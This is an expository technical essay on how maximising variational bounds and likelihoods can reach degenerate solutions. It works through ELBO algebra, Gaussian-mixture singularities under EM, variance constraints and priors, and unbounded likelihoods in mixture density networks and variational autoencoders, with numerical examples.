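# Degenerate solutions of variational training objectives: how optimisers exploit tractable bounds

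## Variational bounds, the KL term and what counts as a degenerate solution

Variational inference methods fit probabilistic models whose exact likelihood is intractable. They replace the log-likelihood with a lower bound that is practical to evaluate and differentiate, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to raise that bound. Variational autoencoders, diffusion models and much of modern Bayesian statistics use this substitution.

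Maximising a tractable bound usually works, but sometimes the optimiser finds parameter settings where the bound is high, or even infinite, while the model gets worse or learns nothing. Such a setting, or a limit of such settings, is a degenerate solution. In posterior collapse, for example, the model can settle at a finite maximum where its hidden variables carry no information about the data. Below, the target is the quantity we want but cannot compute, and the surrogate is the computable quantity used in its place. Objectives are maximised unless stated otherwise, logarithms are natural, and values are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

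### Why the likelihood is out of reach

A latent-variable model accounts for each observation x through an unobserved variable z. The model draws z from a fixed distribution, the prior p(z), and hands it to a decoder, typically a neural network, which outputs a distribution p(x | z) over possible observations. To find out how much probability the model gives to one particular x, one has to add up the contributions of every z that might have produced it:

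p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

Maximum-likelihood training maximises the sum of log p(x) over the data. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, explain that this is difficult because p(x) is an integral over the latent variable z, which has no analytic solution or efficient estimator when the decoder is a neural network. Approximating the integral on a grid with ten points along each of 20 latent dimensions would take 10²⁰ decoder runs for a single x, and the calculation would have to be repeated after every training step. Averaging over random draws from the prior works little better. Almost no z produces anything resembling a given photograph, so a few rare draws dominate the average.

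The problem also arises without neural networks. In *Indirect Variational Inference*, Balke, Bonhomme and Lamadon (2026) model a household's earnings as a persistent component plus temporary shocks, with one latent variable for each year. Grid methods lose accuracy beyond a few years, and simulation methods must evaluate a separate integral for every household in the sample.

The posterior p(z | x), the distribution over the latents once x is known, is intractable for the same reason. By Bayes' rule it equals p(x | z) p(z) / p(x), and the denominator p(x) is the intractable integral.

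### The evidence lower bound

The way round is to bring in a second distribution, q(z | x), simple enough to sample from and evaluate. In a variational autoencoder a second network, the encoder, computes the mean and variance of q from x. Now log p(x) does not depend on z, so averaging it over draws from q changes nothing. Writing p(x) as p(x, z) / p(z | x), then multiplying and dividing by q, gives an exact identity:

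log p(x) = E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z | x)] + E_q[log q(z | x) − log p(z | x)]

Here E_q means the average over z drawn from q. The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(q, p) = E_q[log q(z) − log p(z)]

The KL divergence is never negative, is zero only when the two distributions coincide, and is infinite when q puts probability where p has none. It is also asymmetric, so the order of its arguments matters. Because the last term of the identity cannot be negative, the term before it, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), can never exceed log p(x). *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) reaches the same inequality faster through Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms). The longer derivation also gives the exact gap between the ELBO and log p(x), which is the last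 term of the identity.

Splitting p(x, z) into p(x | z) p(z) yields the two forms that every later case relies on:

ELBO = E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x), p(z))

ELBO = log p(x) − KL(q(z | x), p(z | x))

A computer evaluates the top line, which is a reconstruction term minus the KL term. The reconstruction term measures how well the decoder recovers x from its code, and the KL term penalises codes that stray from the prior. The bottom line shows how the result relates to the target, and the divergence in it is the gap. This gap is easy to confuse with the KL term, but the KL term compares the encoder with the prior and appears in the objective, whereas the gap compares the encoder with the true posterior and can't be computed without the missing log p(x). The KL term can be large even when the gap is zero.

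*ELBO surgery* (Hoffman and Johnson, 2016) notes that the KL term should ideally be small but not zero, because at zero x and z would be almost independent and the latents would be wasted. The paper splits the term's average over N training examples into two non-negative parts: the mutual information between an example's index and its code, which cannot exceed log N, and the divergence between the pooled codes and the prior. Hoffman and Johnson then trained autoencoders on the 60,000 handwritten digits of binarised MNIST. With two latent dimensions, the average KL term was 7.41 nats, of which 7.20 was mutual information. With 20 dimensions, it was 20.2 nats, of which 10.67 was mutual information, close to the ceiling of 11.0, and 9.53 was mismatch with the prior. The 20-dimensional model also had a much better bound, −87.45 against −129.63. A high KL term therefore does not by itself indicate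 a problem, and the total does not show how much comes from useful codes and how much from a badly fitting prior.

### A Gaussian example in numbers

In a small enough model the integral is easy. Let z be a standard Gaussian, let x be z plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and suppose that the observed value is x = 2. Then x has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, and log p(x) = −2.266. The true posterior is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 0.5. For any Gaussian q with mean m and variance s², both terms of the ELBO have closed forms:

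reconstruction = −½ log 2π − ½[(2 − m)² + s²]

KL term = ½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²)

Four choices of q give the following values.

| Choice of q (mean, variance) | Reconstruction | KL term | ELBO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True posterior (1, 0.5) | −1.669 | 0.597 | −2.266 | 0 |
| Right mean, too wide (1, 1) | −1.919 | 0.500 | −2.419 | 0.153 |
| The prior (0, 1) | −3.419 | 0 | −3.419 | 1.153 |
| Near-point at the observation (2, 0.01) | −0.924 | 3.808 | −4.732 | 2.466 |

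In each row the ELBO and the gap sum to −2.266. The true posterior attains the bound exactly, although it has neither the best reconstruction nor the smallest KL term. The near-point q in the last row reconstructs x best but has the worst ELBO, because the KL term contains −log s, which grows without limit as q narrows. Hoffman and Johnson make the same observation by noting that the ELBO contains the entropy of q, which keeps q from collapsing to a point. This penalty grows only logarithmically, however, so each halving of a small standard deviation s adds about log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL term per latent dimension.

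### Density and probability

The logarithms in that example are all of densities. A density is probability per unit of volume, and unlike a probability it has no upper limit. A Gaussian with standard deviation 1 peaks at 0.40, one with standard deviation 0.01 peaks at 39.9, and one with standard deviation one millionth peaks at about 399,000, though the area under each curve is 1. The corresponding log-densities are −0.92, 3.69 and 12.90. Log-densities also depend on the units, so re-expressing a length in metres instead of millimetres adds log 1000, or 6.9 nats. For this reason *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) cautions that the density at a point cannot be interpreted as a probability on its own. Integrating the density over a region gives a probability.

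The effect grows with the number of dimensions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If a decoder predicts them all perfectly, making its spread ten times narrower gains 2.3 nats on each, or about 7,070 nats in total, even if the picture stays the same.

Held-out data offer limited protection against degenerate solutions. Digital images store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a continuous density can place ever narrower spikes on those numbers. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) warns that likelihoods can therefore become arbitrarily high even on test data, since test images use the same whole numbers. The paper's remedy is to add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value before fitting. A spike then covers only a small part of the noisy value's range, and Jensen's inequality shows that the average log-density of the noisy data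 cannot exceed the average log-probability of the original whole-number data. Since no probability exceeds 1, the objective cannot exceed zero.

### When a lower bound can rise to infinity

For all model parameters θ and encoder parameters φ, ELBO(θ, φ) ≤ log p_θ(x). Because the ELBO is a true lower bound, any sequence of settings that sends it to +∞ must also send log p_θ(x) to +∞. The converse is false, because the ELBO can stay bounded while the log-likelihood diverges if q approximates the posterior poorly.

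A slight extension of the Gaussian example shows that the ELBO can diverge even when the approximate posterior is exact. Suppose the decoder outputs a Gaussian with mean b + wz and variance γ, where b, w and γ are all trainable. With the single observation x = 2, setting b = 2 and w = 0 makes the decoder ignore z. The posterior then equals the prior, so an encoder that outputs the prior has a KL term of zero and a gap of zero. The ELBO equals the log-likelihood, −½ log(2πγ), which is 1.38 at γ = 0.01 and 5.99 at γ = 0.000001, and grows without bound as γ approaches zero. A better encoder could not prevent this, since the gap is already zero. The problem is using likelihood as a measure of quality, because a model can increase its likelihood without limit by concentrating all its mass on a training point.

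A dataset with one observation is contrived, and adding a second, different observation would rule out this solution because a single narrow Gaussian cannot cover both. In a mixture of Gaussians, however, one component can still shrink onto a single point while another covers the rest.

By contrast, the log-probability of discrete data, such as text or images with integer pixel values, is never above zero, so a true ELBO is never above zero either. If the training objective for such a model rises above zero and keeps rising, the computed value is no longer a lower bound on log-probability.

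### The general formula

The ELBO is one instance of an older result, the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For a distribution p and a function f,

maximum over q of { E_q[f] − KL(q, p) } = log E_p[exp f]

We can choose any q to make f large on average, but the KL term penalises moving away from p. (Strictly, the left side is a supremum, or least upper bound, which no single q need reach.) The equality holds for the same reason as before. As *Information on trajectories* (2026) sets out, the right side exceeds the bracket by exactly KL(q, q*), where q* is the distribution proportional to p times exp f. Singh, Wongso and colleagues (2025), in *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference*, recover Bayesian inference by taking p to be the prior and f the log-likelihood of the data given the unknown. The bracket then becomes the ELBO, q* the posterior and KL(q, q*) the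 gap. If f is instead a reward and p a reference model, the bracket becomes the objective of reward maximisation under a KL penalty.

Singh and colleagues state the theorem for functions with E_p[exp f] finite, and that condition decides whether the KL penalty can restrain the optimiser. Take p to be a standard Gaussian, let f(z) = az², and let q be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s². The bracket works out as

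(a − ½)s² + ½ + ½ log s²

For a = 0.4, the objective has a maximum of 0.805 at s² = 5, which agrees with log E_p[exp f]. For a = 0.5, the first term vanishes and the objective grows without limit, but only as the logarithm of s. For a = 0.6, it grows in proportion to s² and reaches 12.8 at s² = 100. The KL penalty had its full weight in all three cases, but for a = 0.5 and a = 0.6 it grew too slowly to limit the objective, because f rises in the tails at least as fast as the logarithm of the Gaussian density falls. This cannot happen if f is bounded above by some M, because log E_p[exp f] is then at most M.

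A finite supremum is not always attained. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) requires the average of |f| exp f under p to be finite as well, whereas Singh and colleagues write that q* always attains the supremum. If that average is infinite, both E_q[f] and the KL divergence are infinite at q*, and an optimiser can approach the supremum but not reach it.

The formula can be rearranged to give a lower bound on the KL divergence: KL(q, p) ≥ E_q[f] − log E_p[exp f] for any function f for which E_p[exp f] is finite. Methods that estimate mutual information train a network to represent f. Training changes f but leaves q and p fixed, so only the KL divergence between the data distributions, or a faulty estimate of it, can diverge.

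### Three questions to ask of every case

If the target is unbounded, a tighter bound or a richer encoder cannot cure the divergence and may make the singularity easier to reach. The target itself has to be changed by putting a floor under the variance, adding a prior on the parameters, or adding noise to the data. For a likelihood, the test for unboundedness is whether some setting of the decoder can make the density infinite at the training points. For a Donsker–Varadhan objective with a given f, the test is whether E_p[exp f] is finite.

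Kingma and Welling describe maximising the ELBO as getting two things for one, a better model and a better approximate posterior. That holds when both improve, but the ELBO is the log-likelihood minus the gap, so it can also rise when the gap shrinks and the model gets worse. Suppose again that x = 2, with a decoder of mean wz and variance 1 and an encoder that can output only the prior. Moving w from 1 to 0 lowers the log-likelihood by 0.653 nats, from −2.266 to −2.919, but shrinks the gap by 1.153. The ELBO therefore rises by 0.500, from −3.419 to −2.919. Turner and Sahani (2011) examined this confusion of model improvement with gap reduction in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*.

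Balke and colleagues treat the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood as a penalty on the log-likelihood, and show that the estimates generally converge to parameters other than the true ones, however large the sample. They tested this on a linear Gaussian benchmark, where the exact likelihood is available for comparison. An unrestricted Gaussian q recovered the parameters well, but a q that treated the years as independent produced substantial biases. The biases are worst in directions where the ELBO is nearly flat. They correct for this by simulating data from candidate parameters, running the same variational estimator on the simulated data, and searching for the candidate whose simulated estimate matches the one from the real data.

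Lowering an ELBO is even riskier. In the table above, replacing the true posterior with the near-point lowers the bound by 2.466 nats but leaves the likelihood of x unchanged. Training that aims to make some outputs less likely therefore needs an evidence upper bound (EUBO), which never falls below the log-likelihood, to have a comparable guarantee.

Practitioners drop terms, reweight them and estimate them from samples, so the number they compute may no longer be a lower bound. Multiplying the KL term by a factor above 1 gives a valid but looser bound. A factor below 1 can make the result exceed the log-likelihood. In the Gaussian example, halving the KL term at the true posterior gives −1.967, above the log-likelihood of −2.266. Without the KL term, the best q is a point at z = 2, with a score of −0.919.

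Sampling is harmless in the standard procedure because the estimate from one draw, log p(x, z) − log q(z | x), equals the ELBO on average, as Kingma and Welling show. A single draw can still exceed log p(x). With q equal to the prior, the draw z = 2 also gives −0.919. The estimate is guaranteed to be a lower bound only on average, and applying a nonlinear function to each draw removes that guarantee. In this example, the exponentials of the one-draw estimates average to p(x) itself, 0.104, whereas the exponential of the ELBO is 0.033. Comparing models is also unreliable, even with exact ELBOs, because the difference between two lower bounds does not bound the difference in log-likelihood. Changing w from 0 to 1 in the example above raises the log-likelihood by 0.653 but lowers the ELBO by 0.500.

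## Gaussian mixtures: a likelihood with no maximum

A Gaussian mixture describes a population made up of several groups, each with its own Gaussian distribution. The density is a weighted sum of the component densities, and the latent variable is a label recording which component produced each observation. In 1894, Karl Pearson fitted a two-component mixture to measurements of 1,000 crabs from Naples, whose skewed body proportions suggested that the sample contained two species. He did this by matching moments, which are averages of powers of the data, as Chen (2016) recounts in *Consistency of the MLE under mixture models*. A statistician today would instead maximise the likelihood to find the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE).

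The latent variable is a label with only a handful of possible values, so the integral over it becomes a short sum. We can compute the log-likelihood exactly and do not need a variational bound, but it has no maximum.

### One component shrinking onto one point

In this example, the data are the five observations −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the mixture has two components of equal weight. The broad component has mean 0 and variance 2, the parameters of the best single Gaussian for these data. The narrow component is centred on the observation at 2 and has standard deviation s.

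| s | Log-density at 2 | Sum of log-densities at the other four points | Log-likelihood | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.381 | −8.396 | −9.777 | |
| 0.1 | 0.716 | −9.335 | −8.618 | 1.16 |
| 0.01 | 2.996 | −9.335 | −6.339 | 2.28 |
| 0.001 | 5.296 | −9.335 | −4.039 | 2.30 |

Once s is small, the narrow component contributes nothing at the other four points, and their total log-likelihood settles at −9.335. It would be −6.562 if the broad component had full weight, so halving that weight lowers the total by a fixed 4 log 2, or 2.773 nats. The density at 2 keeps growing in proportion to 1/s, so each further tenfold fall in s adds log 10, or about 2.303 nats, without limit. The mixture overtakes the best single Gaussian, whose log-likelihood is −8.828, at about s = 0.12. Below about s = 0.000018 the mixture's log-likelihood is positive, although it fits the other four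 points no better than before.

The likelihood of a single Gaussian diverges only when all the observations are equal, as in the earlier one-observation example. If we centre the Gaussian on 2 here and shrink its standard deviation to 0.1, the five normalising terms add 6.9 nats to the log-likelihood, but the squared distances to the other four points sum to 30 and subtract 30 / (2 × 0.01) = 1,500 nats. In a mixture, the logarithm applies to the sum of the two component densities, so the broad component keeps the density at those four points above a fixed positive level however narrow the other component becomes.

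Chen shows that the same construction works for any sample. With one component at mean 0 and variance 1, and the other centred on the first observation with standard deviation 1/(2k), the log-likelihood of n observations is at least

log k − ½(x₂² + … + xₙ²) − n log 2π

which goes to infinity with k. He also answers a common objection, that a component mean has zero probability of coinciding exactly with an observation. That is true of a mean fixed in advance, but the optimiser chooses the mean after seeing the data. Lecture notes from MIT add that the divergence can occur at any of the n data points, so the "maximum likelihood estimate" is also highly non-unique.

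The example's origin is slightly uncertain. Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences' *Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2006) credits it to Kiefer and Wolfowitz. Their main result, in *Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* (1956), was instead that maximum likelihood converges to the truth under certain conditions, even with infinitely many nuisance parameters. Le Cam (1990) wrote only that the example may be due to them or to whoever first looked at normal mixtures. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) cites N. E. Day's 1969 work alongside theirs.

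The likelihood has more singularities in several dimensions than in one. Snoussi and Mohammad-Djafari, in *Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture*, prove that it becomes unbounded when a component flattens in just one direction, provided that the component's mean lines up with an observation along that direction and some other component stays regular. Any D points in D dimensions lie on a common hyperplane, so in 50 dimensions a component can collapse onto 50 observations at once. They note that degeneracy becomes more frequent as the dimension grows and less frequent as the sample grows. When they fitted ten Gaussians to 100 points in the plane, maximum likelihood converged to sharp spikes.

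### How the EM algorithm reaches the singularity

The usual way to fit a mixture is expectation–maximisation (EM), which maximises an ELBO in alternating steps. *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization* (Chen, Bayrooti and Morad, 2026) describes EM in this way. The E-step holds the parameters fixed and sets q to the exact posterior over labels, whose probabilities are called responsibilities. This makes the bound equal to the log-likelihood. The M-step then holds q fixed and chooses the weights, means and variances that maximise the bound. No round can lower the log-likelihood, which is normally an advantage, but near a singularity it means that EM cannot return to parameters with a lower likelihood.

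When EM starts from the second row of the table, the narrow component collapses in two steps. It has a responsibility of 0.975 for the observation at 2 and 3.5 × 10⁻²¹ for the observation at 1. The M-step sets its new variance to the responsibility-weighted average of squared distances from its mean, about 3.6 × 10⁻²¹. This reduces s from 0.1 to 6 × 10⁻¹¹, and updating all the parameters raises the log-likelihood from −8.6 to 14.0. In the next step, the computer rounds the responsibility for the observation at 1 to zero, the variance becomes exactly zero, and the density calculation divides by zero. When EM starts from the first row, with s = 1, the component has a responsibility of 0.52 for the observation at 1, so the first step only moves its mean to 1.39 and its standard deviation to 0.74.

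This agrees with a 2003 result by Biernacki and Chrétien. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* summarises their finding that EM is attracted to a degenerate solution when close to it, and diverges extremely fast. The starting values therefore matter a great deal. *Inference for Multivariate Normal Mixtures* (2008) reports simulations of plain EM from ten starting points on each dataset, with 10,000 runs per setting. Some runs degenerated, mostly from one of the two groups of starting values. With two components in two dimensions, more runs degenerated when the true means were further apart.

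The gap doesn't cause the failure, since EM closes it in every round and the ELBO remains a valid bound throughout. The KL term measures how far the responsibilities are from the component weights. With two equally weighted components, it can't exceed log 2 per observation, or 3.47 nats for all five points. At s = 0.001 the reconstruction term is −0.58 and the KL term is 3.46, which gives the −4.04 in the table. The KL term is then almost at its maximum, so it can't offset further growth in the reconstruction term, which has no upper limit.

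### Settling for a good local maximum

Since the global maximum is useless, statisticians look for a good local one. They run EM from many starting points, discard the degenerate runs and keep the highest of the rest. Chen notes that this has good statistical properties in practice and some theory behind it. Peters and Walker (1976), in *An Iterative Procedure for Obtaining Maximum-Likelihood Estimates of the Parameters*, showed that, in large samples, an iterative procedure of this kind converges to the consistent estimate when it starts close enough. (A consistent estimate approaches the true parameters as the sample grows.)

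The theory does not identify the right local maximum, however. The Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences describes a theorem by Harald Cramér which guarantees, for sufficiently smooth models, that some solution of the likelihood equations is consistent. The theorem gives no way to recognise that solution among several, and the consistent solution need not have the highest likelihood.

Discarding solutions with infinite likelihood still leaves spurious ones with finite likelihood. Suppose two observations happen to lie 0.001 apart. A component centred between them with standard deviation 0.0005 gives each a log-density of 6.18 before weighting. A check for zero variance will not catch this solution, yet its likelihood can easily be higher than that of a sensible fit. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* describes the typical signs of such solutions as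 a variance and a weight that are very small relative to those of the other components.

### Constraints and penalties

The alternative is to change the target so that it has a useful maximum. Hathaway (1985), in *A Constrained Formulation of Maximum-Likelihood Estimation for Normal Mixture Distributions*, called the original problem ill-posed and showed that simple constraints give it a strongly consistent global solution. His constraint keeps the ratio of any two component variances above a constant c, which prevents one component's variance from shrinking to zero while the others stay fixed.

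In the five-point example, let c = 0.01. If the narrow component has s = 0.001, the other can have a standard deviation of at most 0.01. Even if we centre it on one of the remaining observations, say 0, the observation at 1 lies at least 100 standard deviations from either centre and lowers the log-likelihood by about 5,000 nats. In the extreme case, c = 1, all components share one variance, and Chen proves that maximum likelihood is then consistent. *On consistency of the MLE under finite mixtures of location-scale distributions* (2025) extends the result beyond Gaussians by showing that the estimated common scale stays away from zero as the data accumulate.

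The guarantee from Hathaway's constraint depends on the choice of c. Tan, Chen and Zhang, in *Consistency of the Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Finite Normal Mixture Models*, point out that it fails if the true variances violate the constraint, so they let c shrink as the sample grows. There is also no rule of thumb for choosing such thresholds on a given dataset, which *Parsimonious mixtures of multivariate contaminated normal distributions* (2013) gives as a reason to avoid them altogether.

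Penalised likelihood replaces the hard limit with a cost. For n observations, Chen proposes adding the following term for each component with standard deviation σ:

−(1/n)(1/σ² + log σ²)

He recommends first dividing σ by the spread of the sample, so that the result does not depend on the units. Without that adjustment, the penalised log-likelihood in the example falls from −10.2 to −27.9, −2,005 and −200,002 as s goes from 1 to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The log-likelihood gains only log(1/s) as the component narrows, whereas the penalty grows as 1/s².

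A penalty this severe at small σ need not distort the fit elsewhere. Chen proves that among n draws from a bounded density, a very narrow interval contains only on the order of log n points. Each of those points can add at most about log(1/σ) to the log-likelihood, so the penalty need only exceed (log n)² log(1/σ) when σ is tiny. At any fixed σ, the penalty must become negligible relative to n, so that the data determine the fit in large samples. Under these conditions the penalised estimate is consistent. In the 2008 simulations, EM on the penalised likelihood never degenerated, as the theory guarantees.

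### Priors and the KL term over the parameters

Chen's penalty is also the logarithm of a Gamma prior on 1/σ². Snoussi and Mohammad-Djafari use the multivariate counterpart, an inverse-Wishart prior on each covariance matrix, and prove that the likelihood times the prior is bounded and goes to zero as any covariance becomes singular. Both methods still return a single best setting of the parameters.

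Variational Bayes instead treats the weights, means and variances as unknowns with a distribution of their own. Its target is the evidence, the density of the data averaged over the prior on those parameters. This average can be finite even when the likelihood is unbounded, because the parameter settings with enormous likelihood occupy very little volume. Suppose the narrow component's mean has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 4. To give the observation at 2 a density of about 0.4/s, the mean must lie within about s of 2. The prior probability that it does shrinks in proportion to s, which cancels the growth in density. When the component's density at 2 is averaged over the mean, the log of the result is −2.124 for s = 1 and −2.112 for s = 0.001, and it does not rise above −2.112 for any s. With a prior of this kind on the means and an inverse-gamma prior on the variances, the evidence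 is finite.

Averaging over settings matters as well as the prior. A uniform prior on s between 0 and 10 is proper, but it adds only a constant to the log-likelihood, so a search for the single best setting would still drive s to 0. The evidence, which averages the likelihood under the same prior, is finite for the five observations.

Variational Bayes maximises a lower bound on the log evidence. Writing θ for all the parameters together, the bound is

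ELBO = E_q[log p(x | z, θ)] − E_q[KL(q(z), p(z | θ))] − KL(q(θ), p(θ))

EM lacks the last term because it uses point values for θ. A component of width s raises the expected log-density only if q(θ) confines the component's mean to within about s of the data point. Each tenfold fall in s then adds 2.3 nats to both the expected log-density and the KL term for the mean, and these cancel in the bound. The KL term for the variance also grows, because q(θ) must concentrate on values of s to which the prior gives almost no probability, so the bound falls as the component narrows.

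A standard variational autoencoder has a KL term over z but none over θ, because the decoder's weights and variance are point estimates with no prior. The KL term therefore does not directly prevent the variance from shrinking to zero, and a neural decoder that outputs its own variances can reach the same singularity.

### The same failure in mixture density networks

In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed the mixture density network, a neural network that takes an input x and outputs the weights, means and variances of a Gaussian mixture over a target y. Training maximises the exact log-likelihood, which has the same singularity here even with one component. Because a training set usually pairs each input with a single target, a sufficiently flexible network can put its mean on that target and shrink the variance there without changing its predictions for other inputs.

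Recent work mostly handles this with a floor on the standard deviation. *Deep Learning Framework for Enhanced Neutrino Reconstruction of Single-line Events* (2025) adds 10⁻⁵ to every standard deviation predicted by its network for the ANTARES undersea neutrino telescope. The developers chose this value after a quick exploration, looking for one small enough not to affect the results but large enough to prevent instability. A floor of 10⁻⁵ caps the log-density of a single output at 10.6 nats. This makes the objective finite, but a network that memorises its training targets still scores best when its standard deviations are at the floor.

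*Estimating Spectrum-Free Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse* (2026) combines a hard floor, added "to prevent variance collapse", with a calibration penalty. The penalty pulls the average squared error, measured in units of the predicted variance, towards 4, the number of output dimensions. This discourages overconfident predictions, but the penalty can stay at zero if the errors and variances shrink together, so only the floor bounds the likelihood.

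More general regularisation also remains common. *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warns that without regularisation or early stopping, mixture density networks are prone to overfitting and unstable training, especially on small or noisy datasets.

Hu and Príncipe (2025), in *Contrastive Entropy Bounds for Density and Conditional Density Decomposition*, change the objective itself. They argue that the usual log-likelihood contains no term for the shape of the model density q, so nothing in it rules out a solution that is just a spike. With p as the data density, they propose maximising

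(∫ p q)² / ∫ q² ≤ ∫ p²

For a Gaussian q with standard deviation s, the denominator is proportional to 1/s. If p is bounded, so is the numerator, and the ratio goes to zero as q narrows. To estimate the upper limit, they treat the data as a mixture of small-variance Gaussians, which again requires choosing a smallest scale by hand. The new objective also needs a batch of samples for each estimate, whereas the log-likelihood is an average over examples. In their comparisons, the new objective outperformed the log-likelihood, but a related objective based on the singular values of a matrix of Gaussian similarities did better than both.

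Chen and colleagues report a different problem in mixture density networks, which they call "mode collapse", where one component becomes too broad and covers several clusters. Their remedy rescales each gradient step according to how strongly it changes the predicted distribution. For a standard deviation σ, it multiplies the ordinary gradient by a factor proportional to σ². A component collapsing onto a point would then shrink by a roughly constant fraction at each step, whereas plain gradient descent would take larger and larger steps. The rescaling slows the approach to the singularity, but the likelihood still has no maximum.

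## Variational autoencoders that learn a variance for each output

A variational autoencoder for continuous data usually has a Gaussian decoder. For each latent z, the network outputs a mean for every pixel or measurement and, in many designs, a variance. Integrating over z gives a Gaussian mixture with infinitely many components, one for each value of z. Mattei and Frellsen (2018) proved in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models* that the likelihood of this infinite mixture is unbounded, like that of a finite Gaussian mixture.

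### A decoder with one hidden unit

They start from the decoder in Kingma and Welling's original paper on variational autoencoders. It has one hidden layer of tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. The means and the logarithms of the variances are linear functions of that layer. The proof needs only one hidden unit. Mattei and Frellsen set the mean's weights to zero and its bias to a training point x_i, so the decoder outputs x_i as its mean whatever z is. The covariance depends on a direction w in latent space and a number α:

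μ(z) = x_i

Σ(z) = exp(α tanh(α w·z) − α) I

Here I is the identity matrix, so all p outputs have the same variance at a given z. As α grows, the tanh turns into a step. Where w·z is negative it approaches −1 and the variance approaches exp(−2α). Where w·z is positive it approaches 1 and the variance approaches 1. A standard Gaussian prior puts half its probability on each side. The model is then close to an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred on x_i, one extremely narrow and one with variance 1, and for large α

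log p(x_i) ≈ pα − log 2 − (p/2) log 2π

log p(x_j) ≈ −½‖x_j − x_i‖² − log 2 − (p/2) log 2π

where x_j is any other training point. Each unit of α adds p nats at x_i and costs the other points nothing, so the log-likelihood goes to infinity. This is Theorem 1. It holds for every training point and every non-zero direction w, which gives infinitely many singularities. The prior need not be Gaussian either. It only has to be continuous with mean zero, because then both sides of the step have positive probability.

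The resulting model is useless. Every component is centred at x_i and spreads equally in all directions, so the density depends only on the distance from x_i and falls as that distance grows. Proposition 1 states this for every α, not just in the limit. For large α, about half of the model's samples are near-copies of one training image, and the rest are that image plus heavy noise. Mattei and Frellsen connect this to mode collapse, in which a generative model's samples have too little variety.

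### Whether the ELBO diverges as well

Theorem 1 concerns the exact likelihood, but training maximises the ELBO, which can stay finite while the likelihood diverges. Mattei and Frellsen expect unregularised training on a tight bound to move towards the singularities, but do not prove it. The derivation below shows that the ELBO diverges along the same sequence of decoders if the encoder can distinguish x_i from the other points and adjust its own variance.

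Let w have length 1 and let u = w·z. Only this latent direction matters, since in all the others the encoder can output the prior and add nothing to the KL term. For x_i, the encoder places the code around u = −1, on the narrow side, where the decoder's log-density is pα − (p/2) log 2π. For every other point, it must place the code on the wide side, say around u = 1 with standard deviation s.

If a draw of u for one of those other points lands on the narrow side, the tiny variance multiplies the squared distance between x_j and x_i by exp(2α), which makes the reconstruction term for that draw hugely negative. A draw from a Gaussian centred on 1 falls below zero with a probability of roughly exp(−1/(2s²)), so the average penalty stays bounded if 1/(2s²) is at least 2α, that is, if s is at most 1/(2√α).

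To leave a margin, take s = 1/(3√α) for every point, including x_i. With a mean of 1 or −1, the Gaussian formula for the KL term gives a cost per point of

½ log(9α) + 1/(18α)

or about half of log α plus 1.1 nats. Let C be the ELBO at α = 0, where every variance is 1 and the encoder can output the prior. For n training points, the ELBO is then

C + pα − n[½ log(9α) + 1/(18α)]

apart from terms that vanish as α grows. The gain is linear in α and the KL cost is logarithmic, so the ELBO goes to infinity for any number of points and outputs.

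The Frey faces are a standard set of 1,965 greyscale pictures of one man's face, each with 560 pixels.

| α | Variance on the narrow side | Gain at x_i | KL term, all images | Net change in ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 5,600 | 4,432 | 1,168 |
| 20 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 11,200 | 5,108 | 6,092 |
| 40 | 1.8 × 10⁻³⁵ | 22,400 | 5,786 | 16,614 |

Below about α = 7, this encoder's KL term exceeds the gain, so it can delay the divergence in a large dataset. It can't prevent the divergence, because doubling α doubles the gain while adding only about 0.35 nats per image to the KL term.

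The gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood also grows. The exact posterior for each point is roughly the half of the prior on that point's side of the step, and its KL divergence from the prior is only log 2. A Gaussian can't take the shape of half a Gaussian, so the encoder's KL divergence from the prior is about ½ log α larger, and this excess is the gap. The ELBO remains a valid lower bound throughout.

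This route would fail with a less flexible encoder. If the encoder's standard deviation were fixed at 1, it would have to move the other codes out to about u = 2√α, and each move would lower the ELBO by 2α nats. For the Frey faces, the total loss would be 3,928α nats, which exceeds the gain of 560α. An encoder that ignored its input would turn the ELBO into an average, over z, of single-Gaussian fits to the whole dataset, and that average has a finite maximum as long as every pixel varies across the images.

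### The experiment on the Frey faces

Mattei and Frellsen trained two models on the Frey faces to see whether an optimiser finds these singularities in practice. Both had five latent dimensions, 200 hidden units and an encoder with a slightly richer covariance than the usual diagonal one. They trained both with Adam, using a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and batches of ten images. They left one model's variances unconstrained and, in the other, kept every eigenvalue of the decoder's covariance (its variance along each principal direction) at or above ξ = 2⁻⁴.

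The ELBO of the unconstrained model appeared to diverge, and as it rose, the models became worse at accounting for new images. The experiment used only one dataset and two models, so it shows that ordinary training can reach the singularities but not how often it does.

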